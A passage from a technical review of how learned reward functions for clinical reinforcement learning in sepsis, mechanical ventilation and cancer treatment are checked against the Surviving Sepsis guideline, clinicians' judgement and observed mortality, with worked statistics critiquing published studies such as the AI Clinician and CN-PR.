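| ARDS | Breaths of 6 ml/kg | 11 ml/kg | Strong | High |
| ARDS | Plateau pressure of at most 30 cmH₂O | 35 cmH₂O | Strong | High |
| Low oxygen without ARDS | Breaths of 6–8 ml/kg | 5 ml/kg | Weak | Low |
| Moderate or severe ARDS | Higher PEEP | Lower PEEP | Weak | Moderate |
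| Poor circulation after 30 ml/kg of fluid | Either: liberal or restrictive further fluid | | Weak | Low |
| Low oxygen, on oxygen therapy | Either: saturation of 90–93% or at least 96% | | Weak | Low |
| Septic shock, vasopressor dose unchanged | Either: mean pressure of 75 or 90 mmHg | | Inferred | None given |

The two options in a pair should be far apart. SCCM accepts a range of about 5 mmHg around the target of 65, so a reward that slightly favours 68 over 65 does not contradict the guideline. For ARDS, the panel compares breaths of 6 ml/kg with breaths above 10 and does not rank 8 against either. The preferred option can also depend on the diagnosis. A reward that always favours smaller breaths would be right for patients with ARDS and wrong for patients without it. SCCM warns that doctors often miss ARDS or diagnose it late, so some patients in the data will be assigned to the wrong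 row.

The last row is an inference, because the panel compares treatment targets and does not say how to value a pressure of 90 reached without extra drug. But if aiming higher brings no benefit, the extra pressure itself should add almost nothing to the reward, and the reward should fall when the extra pressure comes from a higher dose. Using both pairs can reveal a reward function that favors higher blood pressure for its own sake.

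The sepsis reward from medR shows why the pairs should be tested on the whole reward. Its blood pressure score is 0.86 at 65 mmHg, 1 at 75 and 0.86 at 85, so this score does not distinguish the recommended target of 65 from a target of 85. The dose penalty does distinguish them, because one extra vasopressor level lowers the reward by 0.19 over three hours, while moving from 65 to 75 mmHg could add at most 0.14 even if blood pressure were the only term in the potential. The total reward would therefore be higher for the lower target, but it would probably fail the indifference pair, since the blood pressure score drops from 1 at 75 mmHg to 0.71 at 90.

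After the first 30 ml/kg of fluid, SCCM favours neither more nor less fluid for the average patient. It bases the choice on the patient's condition, such as heart failure, and on whether monitored beds are available. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of work on the American quality measure for sepsis care, also concludes that recent trials favour neither strategy. A reward function could sensibly favour less fluid for patients with heart failure and more for other patients, so the researcher should check that the average difference in reward between the two strategies is near zero, rather than require a tie for every patient.

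### Pairs that a reward cannot answer

Most guideline recommendations compare treatments, but many reward functions score only outcomes. A mortality-only reward is zero at every step before the last, so it gives any two treatments the same score before then, which doesn't mean the reward is wrong. The researcher then has to compare value estimates, and a disagreement with the guideline may come from errors in those estimates rather than from the reward. One advantage of value estimates is that potential-based shaping can't change how they rank two treatments for a patient in the same state, although it can change how they rank two states, such as blood pressures of 75 and 90 mmHg.

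Other pairs can't be tested because the treatments are coded too coarsely. For a patient weighing 70 kg, the recommended initial fluid is 2,100 ml and the alternative in the table is 700 ml. Both fall in CN-PR's top fluid level, so they must get the same reward if the other inputs are the same. CN-PR's 25 actions also don't distinguish norepinephrine from dopamine or crystalloid from starch, and they include no ventilator settings.

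The SCCM guideline provides a weak test of CN-PR. Only four of its comparisons rest on high-certainty evidence, and CN-PR cannot represent any of them: norepinephrine over dopamine, crystalloid over starch, lower tidal volumes in ARDS, and a limit on plateau pressure. Researchers can still use the blood pressure pairs if they change the dose along with the pressure and recalculate the SOFA score.

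Results should be reported separately for each recommendation, grouped by strength and certainty. A pooled percentage over patients would mostly reflect whichever recommendation applied most often. A total over recommendations is also weak evidence because there are so few of them. A reward that ranked ten independent preference pairs at random would get at least eight right about 5 per cent of the time.

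### Blood pressure targets and safety penalties in the reward

Researchers can add a guideline to the reward as an extra term, use it as a hard limit on actions, or reserve it for testing the finished system. Drudi, Mollura and Barbieri added one to the reward in *Analysis of Reward Formulation Based on Mean Arterial Pressure in Reinforcement Learning*. They compared two rewards on 20,496 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. One depended only on death within 90 days, and the other also subtracted a penalty when mean arterial pressure fell below 65 mmHg. The 95 per cent lower bound on the policy's estimated value was 88.64 with the penalty and 86.01 without it.

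Drudi and colleagues conclude that the blood pressure term leads to a better policy, but the evidence is thin. A lower bound can rise because the estimate is more precise, even if the policy is no better. They also note that the higher-scoring policy had the more penalising reward, which suggests that they scored each policy with its own reward. The clearest result is that patients with low blood pressure received less fluid and more often received aggressive vasopressor doses. A penalty on low pressure would be expected to produce this change, because vasopressors raise blood pressure directly.

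Their penalty does well on one of the test pairs. It applies only below 65 mmHg, so raising the pressure from 75 to 90 earns no extra reward. But it would penalise keeping the 68-year-old woman from the first example at 62 mmHg, which is within the range SCCM now suggests for her age.

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) changed the reward of the AI Clinician, a system from Imperial College London that recommends fluids and vasopressors in sepsis. The original reward depended only on survival at 90 days. They worked with safety engineers at the University of York to define four hazardous decisions, based on expert opinion and the literature. Central venous pressure (CVP), in the table below, is a rough guide to how much blood is returning to the heart.

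| Patient | Hazardous decision | Clinicians' recorded decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml/h of fluid | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| Mean pressure above 95 mmHg | Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Mean pressure of at most 55 and CVP of at most 5 mmHg | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| Mean pressure of at least 75, CVP of at least 15 mmHg, more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | More than 240 ml/h of fluid | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

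When the scenarios were first used as a test, the original AI Clinician made fewer hazardous decisions than the clinicians in three of them, and the difference in the third row of the table was not statistically significant. The policy was then retrained with 30 points subtracted from the reward whenever a recorded decision matched a scenario. The clinicians had made 21,489 hazardous decisions in 984,269 data points (2.2 per cent). The original policy made 20,079 and the retrained policy made 18,929 (1.9 per cent).

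Festor and colleagues emphasise the 12 per cent reduction relative to clinicians, but compared with the original policy, the new reward removed only 1,150 hazardous decisions, or about 6 per cent. One possible reason is that the original AI Clinician sorted patients into 750 groups and gave each group a single recommendation. If the retrained version did the same, a penalty that applied to only a few patients in a group would rarely change that group's recommendation.

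The estimated value was 90 for the retrained policy, 99.5 for the original and 0 for the clinicians. As Festor and colleagues point out, the penalty itself lowers the value, so the first two figures don't show how much the change might reduce survival. They also set the penalty of 30 by trial and error, raising it until the policy changed. Knox and colleagues include this way of setting a reward among their warning signs.

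The University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), a blog post about the project, describes the original hazard as the lack of hard-coded rules against obviously dangerous decisions. A penalty is not such a rule, because the policy can still choose a hazardous treatment if the expected later reward is high enough, as the 18,929 remaining decisions show.

Some safety requirements can't be added to a reward without other changes. In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2021), Jia, Lawton and colleagues examined sudden changes in vasopressor dose in a different sepsis model. Among 2,160 test patients, 3 per cent had a jump of more than 0.75 µg/kg/min between consecutive steps under the clinicians' treatment, compared with 35 per cent under the learned policy. A reward calculated from only the current state and dose can't penalise a jump, because the previous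 dose isn't one of its inputs. Jia and colleagues added the relative change in dose to the state and put the penalty in the training loss, leaving the reward unchanged. This reduced the share to 8 per cent. They considered the requirement met, although 8 per cent is nearly three times the clinicians' rate.

### Hard limits on ventilator settings

den Hengst, Otten and colleagues (2024), in *Guideline-informed reinforcement learning for mechanical ventilation in critical care*, used a ventilation guideline both as a reward term and as a hard limit. Working with MIMIC-III, they translated the guideline by hand into two kinds of rule. Rules about the patient's condition became shaping rewards. Rules about ventilator settings became a filter that blocks any forbidden action, either after training or during it.

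The timing of the filter matters because each value estimate assumes something about later treatment. With the filter active during training, the target for the estimate is

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'\in\mathcal A_{\text{allowed}}(s')}Q(s',a')$$

so it counts only actions that the policy will be able to take. Suppose treatment A leads to a state where the best action is worth 0.9 but is forbidden, and the best allowed action is worth 0.4. Treatment B leads to a state where the best action is allowed and worth 0.6. If the immediate rewards are equal, a policy that is filtered only after training chooses A, because it expects 0.9, and then gets 0.4. A policy trained with the filter chooses B.

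Both filtered versions were safer than the unrestricted policy, with a limited loss of estimated reward. The reward shaping did not help, which is unsurprising if it was potential-based, because such shaping can help only by making learning easier. In a model-based evaluation, den Hengst and colleagues report lower expected mortality than the clinicians'. However, the effective sample size was low for the learned policies, so the estimates that reweight patient records depended mostly on a few patients.

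They measured safety as the probability of choosing a safe action. For a filtered policy, a good result on this measure shows that the filter works, but it does not test the reward, because the unfiltered policy might have preferred a dangerous setting for every patient. To test the reward, a researcher has to remove the filter and see which actions the policy chooses. The same applies to the restriction on unsafe ventilator settings that *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* recommends.

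Newer ventilation work often combines several of these uses. *VentAgent* (2026) penalises high plateau pressure, driving pressure (roughly, plateau pressure minus PEEP) and mechanical power in its reward, and keeps six ventilator settings within clinical safety limits. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds its reward from ventilator-free days and physiological targets. For such systems, agreement with lung-protective guidance mostly confirms that training did what the designers intended.

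### Keeping a guideline for testing

Agreement with a guideline is independent evidence for a reward only if the guideline was not used to make that reward. Otherwise, a researcher who finds disagreement can adjust the reward until the disagreement disappears, whether or not the reward is otherwise better. In an extreme case, a reward could give one point for each recommendation followed and nothing for survival. It would rank every preference pair correctly, but it would not reward a policy for keeping patients alive where no recommendation applied.

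*Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) comes closer to a held-out test, because its intermediate reward uses a mortality prediction score, Apache II, while the trained policies are compared with guideline ranges for ventilator settings. A policy trained with DDQN, a standard algorithm, recommended settings outside these ranges. The comparison tests the whole system, so the fault may lie in the algorithm's value estimates rather than in the reward.

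Guidelines can also influence a reward indirectly. Clinicians follow them, so a reward fitted to clinicians' choices will agree with them to some extent. Language models have probably been trained on them. The model that scored discharge summaries for CN-PR came out in August 2025, so its training data could easily have included the 2021 edition. It could not have been trained on the 2026 edition, which has 46 statements on matters that earlier editions did not address. Those statements provide a more independent test, though the model may have been trained on reports of the trials behind them.

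A researcher who wants to use part of a guideline in training can reserve the rest for testing, but should divide it by topic. The blood pressure targets for younger and older patients, for example, are too similar to train on one and test on the other. Training on blood pressure recommendations and testing on fluid recommendations would be a more convincing check.

### Where guidelines are a poor standard

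A weak recommendation leaves room for reasonable doctors to choose differently, so disagreement in 30 per cent of patients may be acceptable. NEJM Clinician's *Updated Surviving Sepsis Guidelines* notes that the panel considers cost, equity, feasibility and patients' values as well as what helps the patient. A reward based on survival alone could differ from a recommendation for any of these reasons.

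Guidelines make no recommendation on many decisions. CN-PR's 25 actions form 300 pairs, and the SCCM guideline ranks very few of them for a patient who has already received her initial fluid and reached her target pressure. The panel explicitly finds the evidence insufficient in some cases, such as midodrine, an oral blood pressure drug. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* criticises existing guidelines for offering one-size-fits-all advice and not addressing personalised settings for PEEP, oxygen or breath size. *Learning to Behave* (den Hengst, 2023) counts medical guidelines among the instructions that people typically leave incomplete. Agreement with guidelines is therefore least informative about personalised dosing, the main promise of clinical reinforcement learning.

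Recommendations also change. The 2026 edition is the fifth update and follows one in 2021. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes a pressure above 65 mmHg as the traditional target and argues that a single target is not appropriate for everyone. The separate range for older patients partly reflects this view. Doctors treated the patients in MIMIC-III between 2001 and 2012, so a reward fitted to their choices may conflict with the current guideline simply because practice has changed. The conflict is still a problem if a hospital plans to use the reward today.

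Even a sound recommendation has exceptions. Doctors may keep a patient's blood pressure very high after some kinds of brain haemorrhage, which would count as hazardous under the AI Clinician's second scenario. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients whose doctors had limited or withdrawn treatment, but they expect that some dying patients with untreated low blood pressure remained. These patients inflate the count of hazardous decisions, and the policy then learns from penalties in cases where nobody made a mistake.

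A policy can also reach a target by harmful means. Xu and colleagues warn that a rule such as +1 for a mean arterial pressure between 70 and 80 mmHg is likely to encourage actions that raise the pressure directly. Similarly, a ventilator can keep plateau pressure below 30 cmH₂O by giving breaths so small that carbon dioxide builds up. An extra pair of hypothetical patients can test whether a reward function has this problem. One has a pressure of 66 mmHg on the highest vasopressor level, with rising lactate. The other has a pressure of 63 mmHg without vasopressors, with falling lactate. The second patient is clearly doing better, but a reward that only penalises pressures below 65 mmHg would favour the first.

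### Using disagreements to find cases

These limits make a guideline less reliable for scoring a reward function, but researchers can still use disagreements to choose which patients to review. They can list the recorded steps where the reward contradicts a recommendation, starting with strong recommendations and large differences in reward, and have a clinician read the records. The cause may be a faulty reward, a patient who was an exception to the guideline, a missing measurement, or a recommendation that fits the situation poorly.

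Festor and colleagues similarly examined the clinicians' own decisions. In more than half of the steps with a mean pressure below 55 mmHg, patients received no vasopressor and little or no fluid. Festor and colleagues trained a model to predict when this happened and found that these decisions were associated with low SOFA scores and low lactate. They suggest that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. If so, the scenario is too broad, and a reward function should not be penalized for favoring the doctors' decisions in those patients. The smallest scenario includes 356 hazardous decisions, so at five minutes each a clinician could review all of them in about 30 hours.

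## Agreement with clinicians' judgement

Guidelines leave most individual doses to the doctor, so researchers also compare learned rewards with clinicians' judgement. The phrase "expert agreement" covers several comparisons. If clinicians agree with the labels used to fit a reward, that supports the training data. If they agree with the reward's ranking of trajectories, that supports the fitted reward. If the trained policy chooses the same treatments as clinicians did, that shows only that it resembles current practice. A reward can do well on one of these comparisons and badly on the others.

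### The labels behind CN-PR

Tan and colleagues checked the labels. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, independently read 150 discharge summaries and gave each a quality score and a relevance score, using the same instructions as the language model. The measure of agreement was *quadratic-weighted kappa*, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones and corrects for chance:

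$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of summaries that got score $i$ from one rater and $j$ from the other. $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if each rater used each score just as often but assigned the scores to summaries at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. If the squared difference between the two raters' scores averages 0.3 and would average 3 under random assignment, kappa is 0.9.

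| Score and raters | Weighted kappa | Same score | Within one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, model and clinician | 0.910 | 72.2% | 98.9% |
| Quality, two clinicians | 0.917 | 73.6% | 99.8% |
| Relevance, model and clinician | 0.661 | 48.7% | 80.3% |
| Relevance, two clinicians | 0.684 | 51.8% | 82.1% |

The model agreed with a clinician on quality about as well as two clinicians agreed with each other. The model and the clinicians were all less consistent on relevance. This inconsistency matters for training because rating the relevance of both summaries in a pair 0.9 instead of 0.7 raises the pair's weight by 65 per cent.

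The kappa for quality is high partly because a discharge summary normally states whether the patient died, which separates scores 1 and 2 from the rest. If scores 1 to 5 had the same made-up shares as before (5, 10, 10, 40 and 35 per cent), two raters who noticed only whether the patient died, and otherwise picked scores at random in those proportions, would reach a kappa of 0.68.

Kappa could also be much lower among survivors. The percentages in the table imply an average squared difference of at least 0.27 between two clinicians and at least 0.31 between the model and a clinician. If the differences were that large among survivors alone, and again using the made-up shares, kappa would be at most about 0.70 between clinicians and 0.65 between the model and a clinician. CN-PR is supposed to improve on a mortality-only reward by telling survivors apart, so a separate kappa for survivors would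 be more useful than the overall figure.

The study also can't show whether the scoring instructions are right. If scoring an expected death above an abrupt one is a mistake, clinicians who follow the instructions will make the same mistake as the model.

None of this tests the fitted reward, because the clinicians rated summaries and not the network's output. If the network returned zero for every patient, kappa would still be 0.910. The rank correlation was 0.923 between the model's scores and a clinician's, and 0.63 between the reward and the model's scores. If both figures held for the same patients, the correlation between the reward and the clinician's scores would lie in the range

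$$0.923\times0.63\pm\sqrt{(1-0.923^2)(1-0.63^2)}$$

This runs from 0.28 to 0.88, so the reward could rank patients much as clinicians do or only loosely resemble their ranking.

### Comparing trajectories without the outcome

Researchers can test the reward itself by showing clinicians two held-out trajectories at a time and asking which patient's course went better. This is the preference check from autonomous driving, with clinicians as the judges. The clinicians should see the vital signs, laboratory results and doses that the reward network receives, but not the reward, the discharge summary or the outcome. The two patients should be about equally ill at the start, because otherwise a reward that simply falls as SOFA rises would agree with the clinicians on most pairs. The most useful pairs are those ranked differently by CN-PR and a simpler reward, such as the one based on SOFA and lactate.

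Several clinicians need to judge each pair, because the reward's agreement with clinicians means little without their agreement with one another. Suppose that every pair has a right answer, which each clinician independently finds with probability $q$. Two clinicians then agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. If they agree on 80 per cent of pairs, $q$ is 0.89, so even a perfect reward would agree with a single clinician only 89 per cent of the time. A reward that is right with probability $r$ agrees with a clinician with probability

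$$rq+(1-r)(1-q)$$

An observed agreement of 75 per cent would mean that the reward is right on 82 per cent of pairs, somewhat less often than a clinician is. With 200 pairs, the 95 per cent margin of error on the agreement is about 6 points. Judging that many pairs at three minutes each would take each clinician ten hours.

In the same example, three clinicians would all agree on 70 per cent of pairs, and their answer would almost always be right. If the reward contradicts a unanimous panel, it is probably wrong. But this calculation assumes that clinicians make independent errors. Doctors from one unit may share a mistaken belief, for example that plenty of early fluid is always a good sign, and a reward with the same bias would do well on the test.

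Clinicians who know the outcome tend to judge earlier decisions by it. Suppose two patients have nearly identical first 72 hours, and one dies of a blood clot in the lungs ten days later. A clinician who knows this will probably rate the survivor's care as better, and may well find a reason in the record, such as two litres of fluid on the first day. A blinded clinician would call the pair a tie. Knowing the outcomes therefore makes clinicians agree more with one another, and with any reward that includes survival, even if they have learned nothing about the treatment.

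Xu and colleagues describe a similar problem with the language model they used as a scorer. It was given each patient's outcome, and they report that hindsight bias led it to hallucinate credit or blame along the trajectory. Researchers could measure this effect in clinicians by showing two groups the same pairs and including the outcomes for only one group. Clinicians need to be blinded to outcomes when they judge decisions, but not when they judge results, because nobody can compare a full recovery with permanent dialysis without knowing which patient had which.

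### Indifference points

Even a correct ranking doesn't show how much the reward values one difference compared with another. Knox and colleagues' check for this uses three trajectories, where $A$ is worse than $B$ and $B$ is worse than $C$. The *indifference point* is the probability $p$ at which $B$ is worth exactly as much as a gamble between the other two:

$$G(B)=p\,G(C)+(1-p)\,G(A)$$

Suppose a reward function gives 15 for survival and −15 for death, and subtracts 0.5 for each step of organ support. Without discounting, 60 steps of support subtract 30 points, which equals the difference between survival and death. A patient who survives after 61 steps of support gets a lower return than one who dies without any. With four-hour steps, 60 steps take ten days, so this can't happen within a 72-hour record. With hourly steps, they take two and a half days. Discounting by 0.99 per step lowers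 the break-even point from 60 steps to about 47 if both stays are equally long, because it shrinks the final reward more than the earlier penalties.

The same reward can distort decisions well before that point. Certain survival with 20 steps of support ($B$) returns 5, survival without support ($C$) returns 15, and death without support ($A$) returns −15. Then $p$ is two-thirds, so a policy that maximises this reward would accept up to a one-in-three risk of death to avoid 20 steps of support. If clinicians would accept a risk of at most 1 in 100, the cost per step should be 0.015.

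Knox and colleagues made this calculation for nine driving reward functions, comparing a parked car with one that sometimes crashes. Even under the most cautious function, driving scored higher than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as they estimated drunk American 16- and 17-year-olds do.

A network such as CN-PR has no separate reward for survival, but researchers can use the average returns of recorded patients instead. $A$, $B$ and $C$ could be patients with quality scores of 1, 3 and 5. CN-PR's loss function sets the same margin between scores 5 and 3 as between 3 and 1. If the fitted returns are also evenly spaced, $p$ is one half. Surviving for certain but with new dependence on dialysis would then be worth no more than a coin toss between good recovery and abrupt death. The kappa study could not detect this, because clinicians can agree on every score without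 agreeing on how far apart the scores should be.

Patients may also weigh these risks differently from physicians. Templin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, simulated a model that combines physicians' and community members' responses using a single learned weight. The weight shifted towards physicians when the community's responses were noisier, and towards the community when the physicians' responses were more biased. Asking both groups for their indifference points and reporting the answers separately would be simpler.

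### Matching the treatment of survivors

Xu and colleagues counted the steps at which each policy chose the same treatment as the clinician, using only patients who survived. They argue that high agreement suggests a policy has learned safe, effective behaviour from successful cases.

In sepsis, policies trained on eight different rewards matched the clinicians' combination of fluid and vasopressor levels at 24.8 to 27.7 per cent of steps. Random choice among the 25 combinations would match at 4 per cent. Agreement was 30 to 34 per cent for fluids alone and about 78 per cent for vasopressors alone.

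These figures hardly distinguish the rewards. medR had the highest joint agreement at 27.70 per cent, but the reward that GPT-5 wrote in one attempt reached 27.63 per cent. Vasopressor agreement differed by less than one percentage point across all eight rewards. This may be because survivors received no vasopressor at most steps, in which case a policy that never gave any would score about as well.

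Survival doesn't show that the treatment was good, either. Xu and colleagues themselves point out that a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very ill one may die despite the best care. Suppose 1,000 similar patients receive one of two treatments, and 95 per cent survive with the better one and 90 per cent with the worse. If clinicians give the worse treatment to 800 of them, 720 of the 910 survivors will have received it. A policy that always recommends the worse treatment then matches the clinicians for 79 per cent of survivors, while one that always recommends the better treatment matches them for only 21 per cent, although it would save 50 more patients per thousand.

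It helps to calculate the agreement rate among patients who died as well. In this example, the better policy matches the clinicians for 11 per cent of these patients and the worse policy for 89 per cent, so agreement is higher among survivors for the better policy and lower for the worse one. In real records, confounding by severity can reverse this pattern.

Exact matching also penalizes a difference of one fluid level as much as a difference of four. Weighted kappa would correct this and remove the credit for always choosing the most common dose. Another option is a *set-valued policy*, which Templin and colleagues describe as one that recommends every treatment whose expected return is close to the best. A clinician's choice then counts as a match if it is in the set. Researchers should also report the size of the sets, because a set of all 25 treatments always matches.

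### Rewards inferred from clinicians' actions

Action agreement is especially weak evidence for a reward learned by inverse reinforcement learning, because the method fits the reward to clinicians' actions. A high match on new patients shows that the fit generalises, but not that the clinicians were right.

Yu and colleagues tested their inferred reward for ventilation and sedation on 141 admissions. The resulting policy matched 53.9 per cent of the clinicians' combined actions. A policy trained with seven equal weights matched 53.5 per cent, although the inferred weights range from 0.02 to 0.28. Policies trained on very different rewards can therefore agree with clinicians almost equally well, and the 0.4-point difference is poor evidence of which weights the clinicians had in mind.

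The policy matched 99.7 per cent of ventilation decisions, but high agreement is easy to reach because the steps are only ten minutes long and the state includes whether the patient is on the ventilator. For a patient who comes off the ventilator once in five days, a rule that always keeps the current ventilation status would be right at 719 of 720 steps, or 99.9 per cent.

The inferred reward may even favour keeping patients on the ventilator. Yu and colleagues describe the term with the largest weight, 0.28, as a penalty for each hour of ventilation. However, their printed formula adds this term instead of subtracting it, and they restrict the weights to between 0 and 1. If the code matches the formula, each ten-minute step on the ventilator adds 0.28 to the reward and each step off it adds at most 0.12, leaving aside the term for vital signs. Over a day, the totals are about 40 and at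 most 17, while taking the patient off the ventilator adds 0.18 once. A policy trained on such a reward could still match most of the clinicians' decisions, because ventilated patients stay on the ventilator at most steps.

Agreement on the sedative dose was highest for the patients whose care had gone worst:

| Test patients | Inferred weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| One intubation, successful breathing trials | 44.5% | 44.4% |
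| One intubation, failed breathing trials | 48.5% | 48.4% |
| More than one intubation | 63.4% | 62.8% |

Yu and colleagues call the first group expert data and attribute the other two to wrong decisions about weaning or sedation. The policy therefore agrees most with the decisions they consider worst. They suggest that experts' reward functions are harder to recover. Another explanation is that patients who need a second intubation spend longer on a steady dose, which is easier to predict.

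### Judges that compare plans with a clinician's

Exact matching is a particular problem in cancer treatment, where oncologists often have several defensible options for the same patient. *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that allows for this. A small language model starts with a one-line summary of a patient, requests information from the record for up to five turns, and recommends a first treatment. GPT-5.2 then compares the model's work with the plan and reasoning that the patient's own oncologist documented, and gives 0 to 5 points each for information gathering, choice of regimen and reasoning. The reward is the total divided by 15, with deductions for formatting errors and for failing to recommend anything.

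An identical regimen gets the highest score, but a clinically equivalent one can get substantial credit. Choosing the wrong class of treatment lowers the score much more than leaving out a secondary component. This is fairer than exact matching, but it makes the reward depend on what the judge considers equivalent and how many points it deducts for a difference.

The size of that deduction could determine the result of the main comparison with humans. Four oncologists planned treatment for 34 of the test patients under the same rules. They averaged 2.91 points for the regimen, and the best trained model averaged 3.38. Total reward was 0.573 for the oncologists and 0.600 for the model. A one-point deduction from 16 of the oncologists' 34 plans, for being equivalent but not identical to the documented plan, would explain the whole difference in regimen scores. The software that answers requests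 may also have misled the oncologists, because it returns the closest available entry when the record lacks the information. Chen and colleagues treat the comparison as preliminary.

The oncologists' score is still a useful reference point, like the agreement between clinicians in a blinded comparison. The reward measures similarity to one doctor's plan at one hospital, not patients' later survival. A model that scores well above other oncologists may have learned that hospital's habits rather than better treatment.

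Researchers can test such a judge by having a second oncologist write a plan for each patient. The judge scores each plan against the other, and equivalent plans should get similar scores whichever one is the reference. As a negative control, the judge can score each plan against the documented plan of a randomly chosen patient. If the average score hardly falls, the judge mostly rewards common regimens and fluent reasoning.

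## Do value estimates track observed outcomes?

A policy chooses between treatments by comparing their value estimates, so even a sound reward leads to bad recommendations if the estimates are wrong. A common check groups recorded treatments by estimated value and looks at patient mortality in each group. Several papers also use the resulting curve of mortality against estimated value to predict mortality under a new policy, which is much less reliable.

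### Grouping patients by predicted return

Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) proposed the procedure in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*. They used data from 17,898 patients with sepsis in MIMIC-III and a reward based only on mortality, with +15 for survival and −15 for death in hospital.

1. They took 80 per cent of the patients for training and sorted their states into 1,250 clusters.
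2. They estimated the value of the clinicians' treatments in each cluster.
3. They looked up the value of every recorded step of the other 3,580 patients, and labelled the step 1 if the patient later died and 0 if the patient survived.
4. They divided the values into bins and plotted the average label in each bin, which is the mortality.

For the second step they used SARSA, an algorithm that goes through the recorded steps and repeatedly applies

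$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $a'$ is the treatment that the clinician actually gave next. The estimates therefore predict the return if clinicians keep choosing treatments as they usually do.

Mortality generally fell as the predicted return rose. The curve was uneven at the low end, which Raghu and colleagues attributed to the small number of examples there. At the clinicians' average return, the curve gave a mortality of 13.9 per cent, close to the 13.7 per cent of test patients who died, and they took this as a sign of good calibration. But they built the curve from those same patients. The bins' mortality rates, weighted by size, always average to the overall rate, so the two figures will be close for any roughly straight curve, including a flat one where mortality doesn't vary with predicted return.

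A value estimate is a forecast that a model fitted to other patients makes before the rest of the stay has happened. Correlating outcomes with the reward itself instead uses the rewards a patient actually collected, which include the death under a mortality-only reward. If mortality doesn't fall as value estimates rise, either the reward or the forecast may be bad. Perera and colleagues compared Smart Imitator with older methods, including NFQ and D3QN, which they trained on the same reward for sepsis. Mortality fell consistently as D3QN's estimates rose but sometimes rose with NFQ's, so the reward alone can't explain the failure. A researcher can separate the two causes by also plotting mortality against the return that each patient went on to collect. If mortality falls as the return rises but not as the estimates rise, the problem is in the estimates.

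How much a falling curve proves also depends on the reward. With rewards of $\pm R$ for survival and death and no discounting, the value of a state in which a share $m$ of patients die is

$$Q=R(1-2m)$$

When a reward uses deaths, the value estimate is a prediction of death on another scale, and a falling curve shows that the prediction works on new patients. A falling curve is more informative for a reward like Smart Imitator's, which was learned without using deaths.

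### How later studies used the curve

*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) plots mortality against estimated value for 21,189 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, using 20 bins. Mortality fell steadily as the value rose. Each estimate is the value expected if the learned policy, not the clinician, makes every decision after the recorded treatment. A patient with a high estimate can still die because her doctors later treated her differently, so a local rise in mortality along the curve does not necessarily mean the estimates are wrong.

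*Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) applied the procedure to learned rewards. Yu and Huang used inverse reinforcement learning to weight changes in up to six quantities: SOFA, a shorter bedside version of SOFA, mean arterial pressure, lactate, arterial oxygen and prothrombin time (how long blood takes to clot). Different combinations of these quantities gave seven rewards. They fitted the values on 80 per cent of 14,012 patients and drew the curve from the rest. The policy with the best result used a reward based on blood pressure, lactate, oxygen and prothrombin time, and had an estimated mortality of 11.3 per cent, against 14.5 per cent for clinicians.

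*Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* presents a system called EZ-Vent. Its reward combines survival with keeping oxygen saturation between 94 and 98 per cent and mean arterial pressure between 70 and 80 mmHg. Mortality was lower when expected return was higher, both in eICU, a database from many American hospitals, and in MIMIC-IV, which was not used for training. Patients also spent more time within the two target ranges when expected return was higher, which is unsurprising because the reward includes those targets.

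In 2025, Perera and colleagues reported falling curves for Smart Imitator, and Xu, Perera and colleagues (2025), in *medDreamer*, did so for a system that trains its policy partly on a learned simulator of patients. All these studies except that of Liu and colleagues converted the returns of new policies into mortality rates:

| Study and data | Patients in the cohort | Clinicians' mortality | Best policy's estimated mortality |
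|---|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues, sepsis | 17,898 | 13.9% | 11.2% |
| Yu and Huang, sepsis | 14,012 | 14.5% | 11.3% |
| EZ-Vent, ventilation, eICU | 21,595 | 14.3% | 12.1% |
| EZ-Vent, ventilation, MIMIC-IV | 5,105 | 30.6% | 29.1% |
| Perera and colleagues, sepsis | 12,305 | 21.4% | 11.9% |
| Xu and colleagues, sepsis | 21,233 | 22.1–24.8% (95% interval) | 14.3% |
| Xu and colleagues, ventilation, eICU | 21,595 | 18.3% | 12.4% |

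The EZ-Vent study reports observed mortality under clinicians in eICU as 14.3 per cent, but its description of the cohort gives 18.2 per cent. Xu and colleagues report 18.3 per cent for the same number of patients from the same database. The clinicians' figure should be easy to get right because these patients' outcomes are known. The unexplained gap of 3.9 points between EZ-Vent's two figures is larger than its reported 2.2-point improvement over clinicians.

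### Curves that sloped the wrong way

Some of the comparison methods in these papers had curves that rose, at least in places, but their estimated outcomes were still better than the clinicians'. For diabetes, the bad outcome was an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months) of 7 per cent or more at the end of treatment.

| Task | Method | Curve | Estimated bad outcomes | Clinicians |
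|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | NFQ | Rose in places | 16.0% | 21.4% |
| Sepsis | IC-GAIL | Rose in places | 18.3% | 21.4% |
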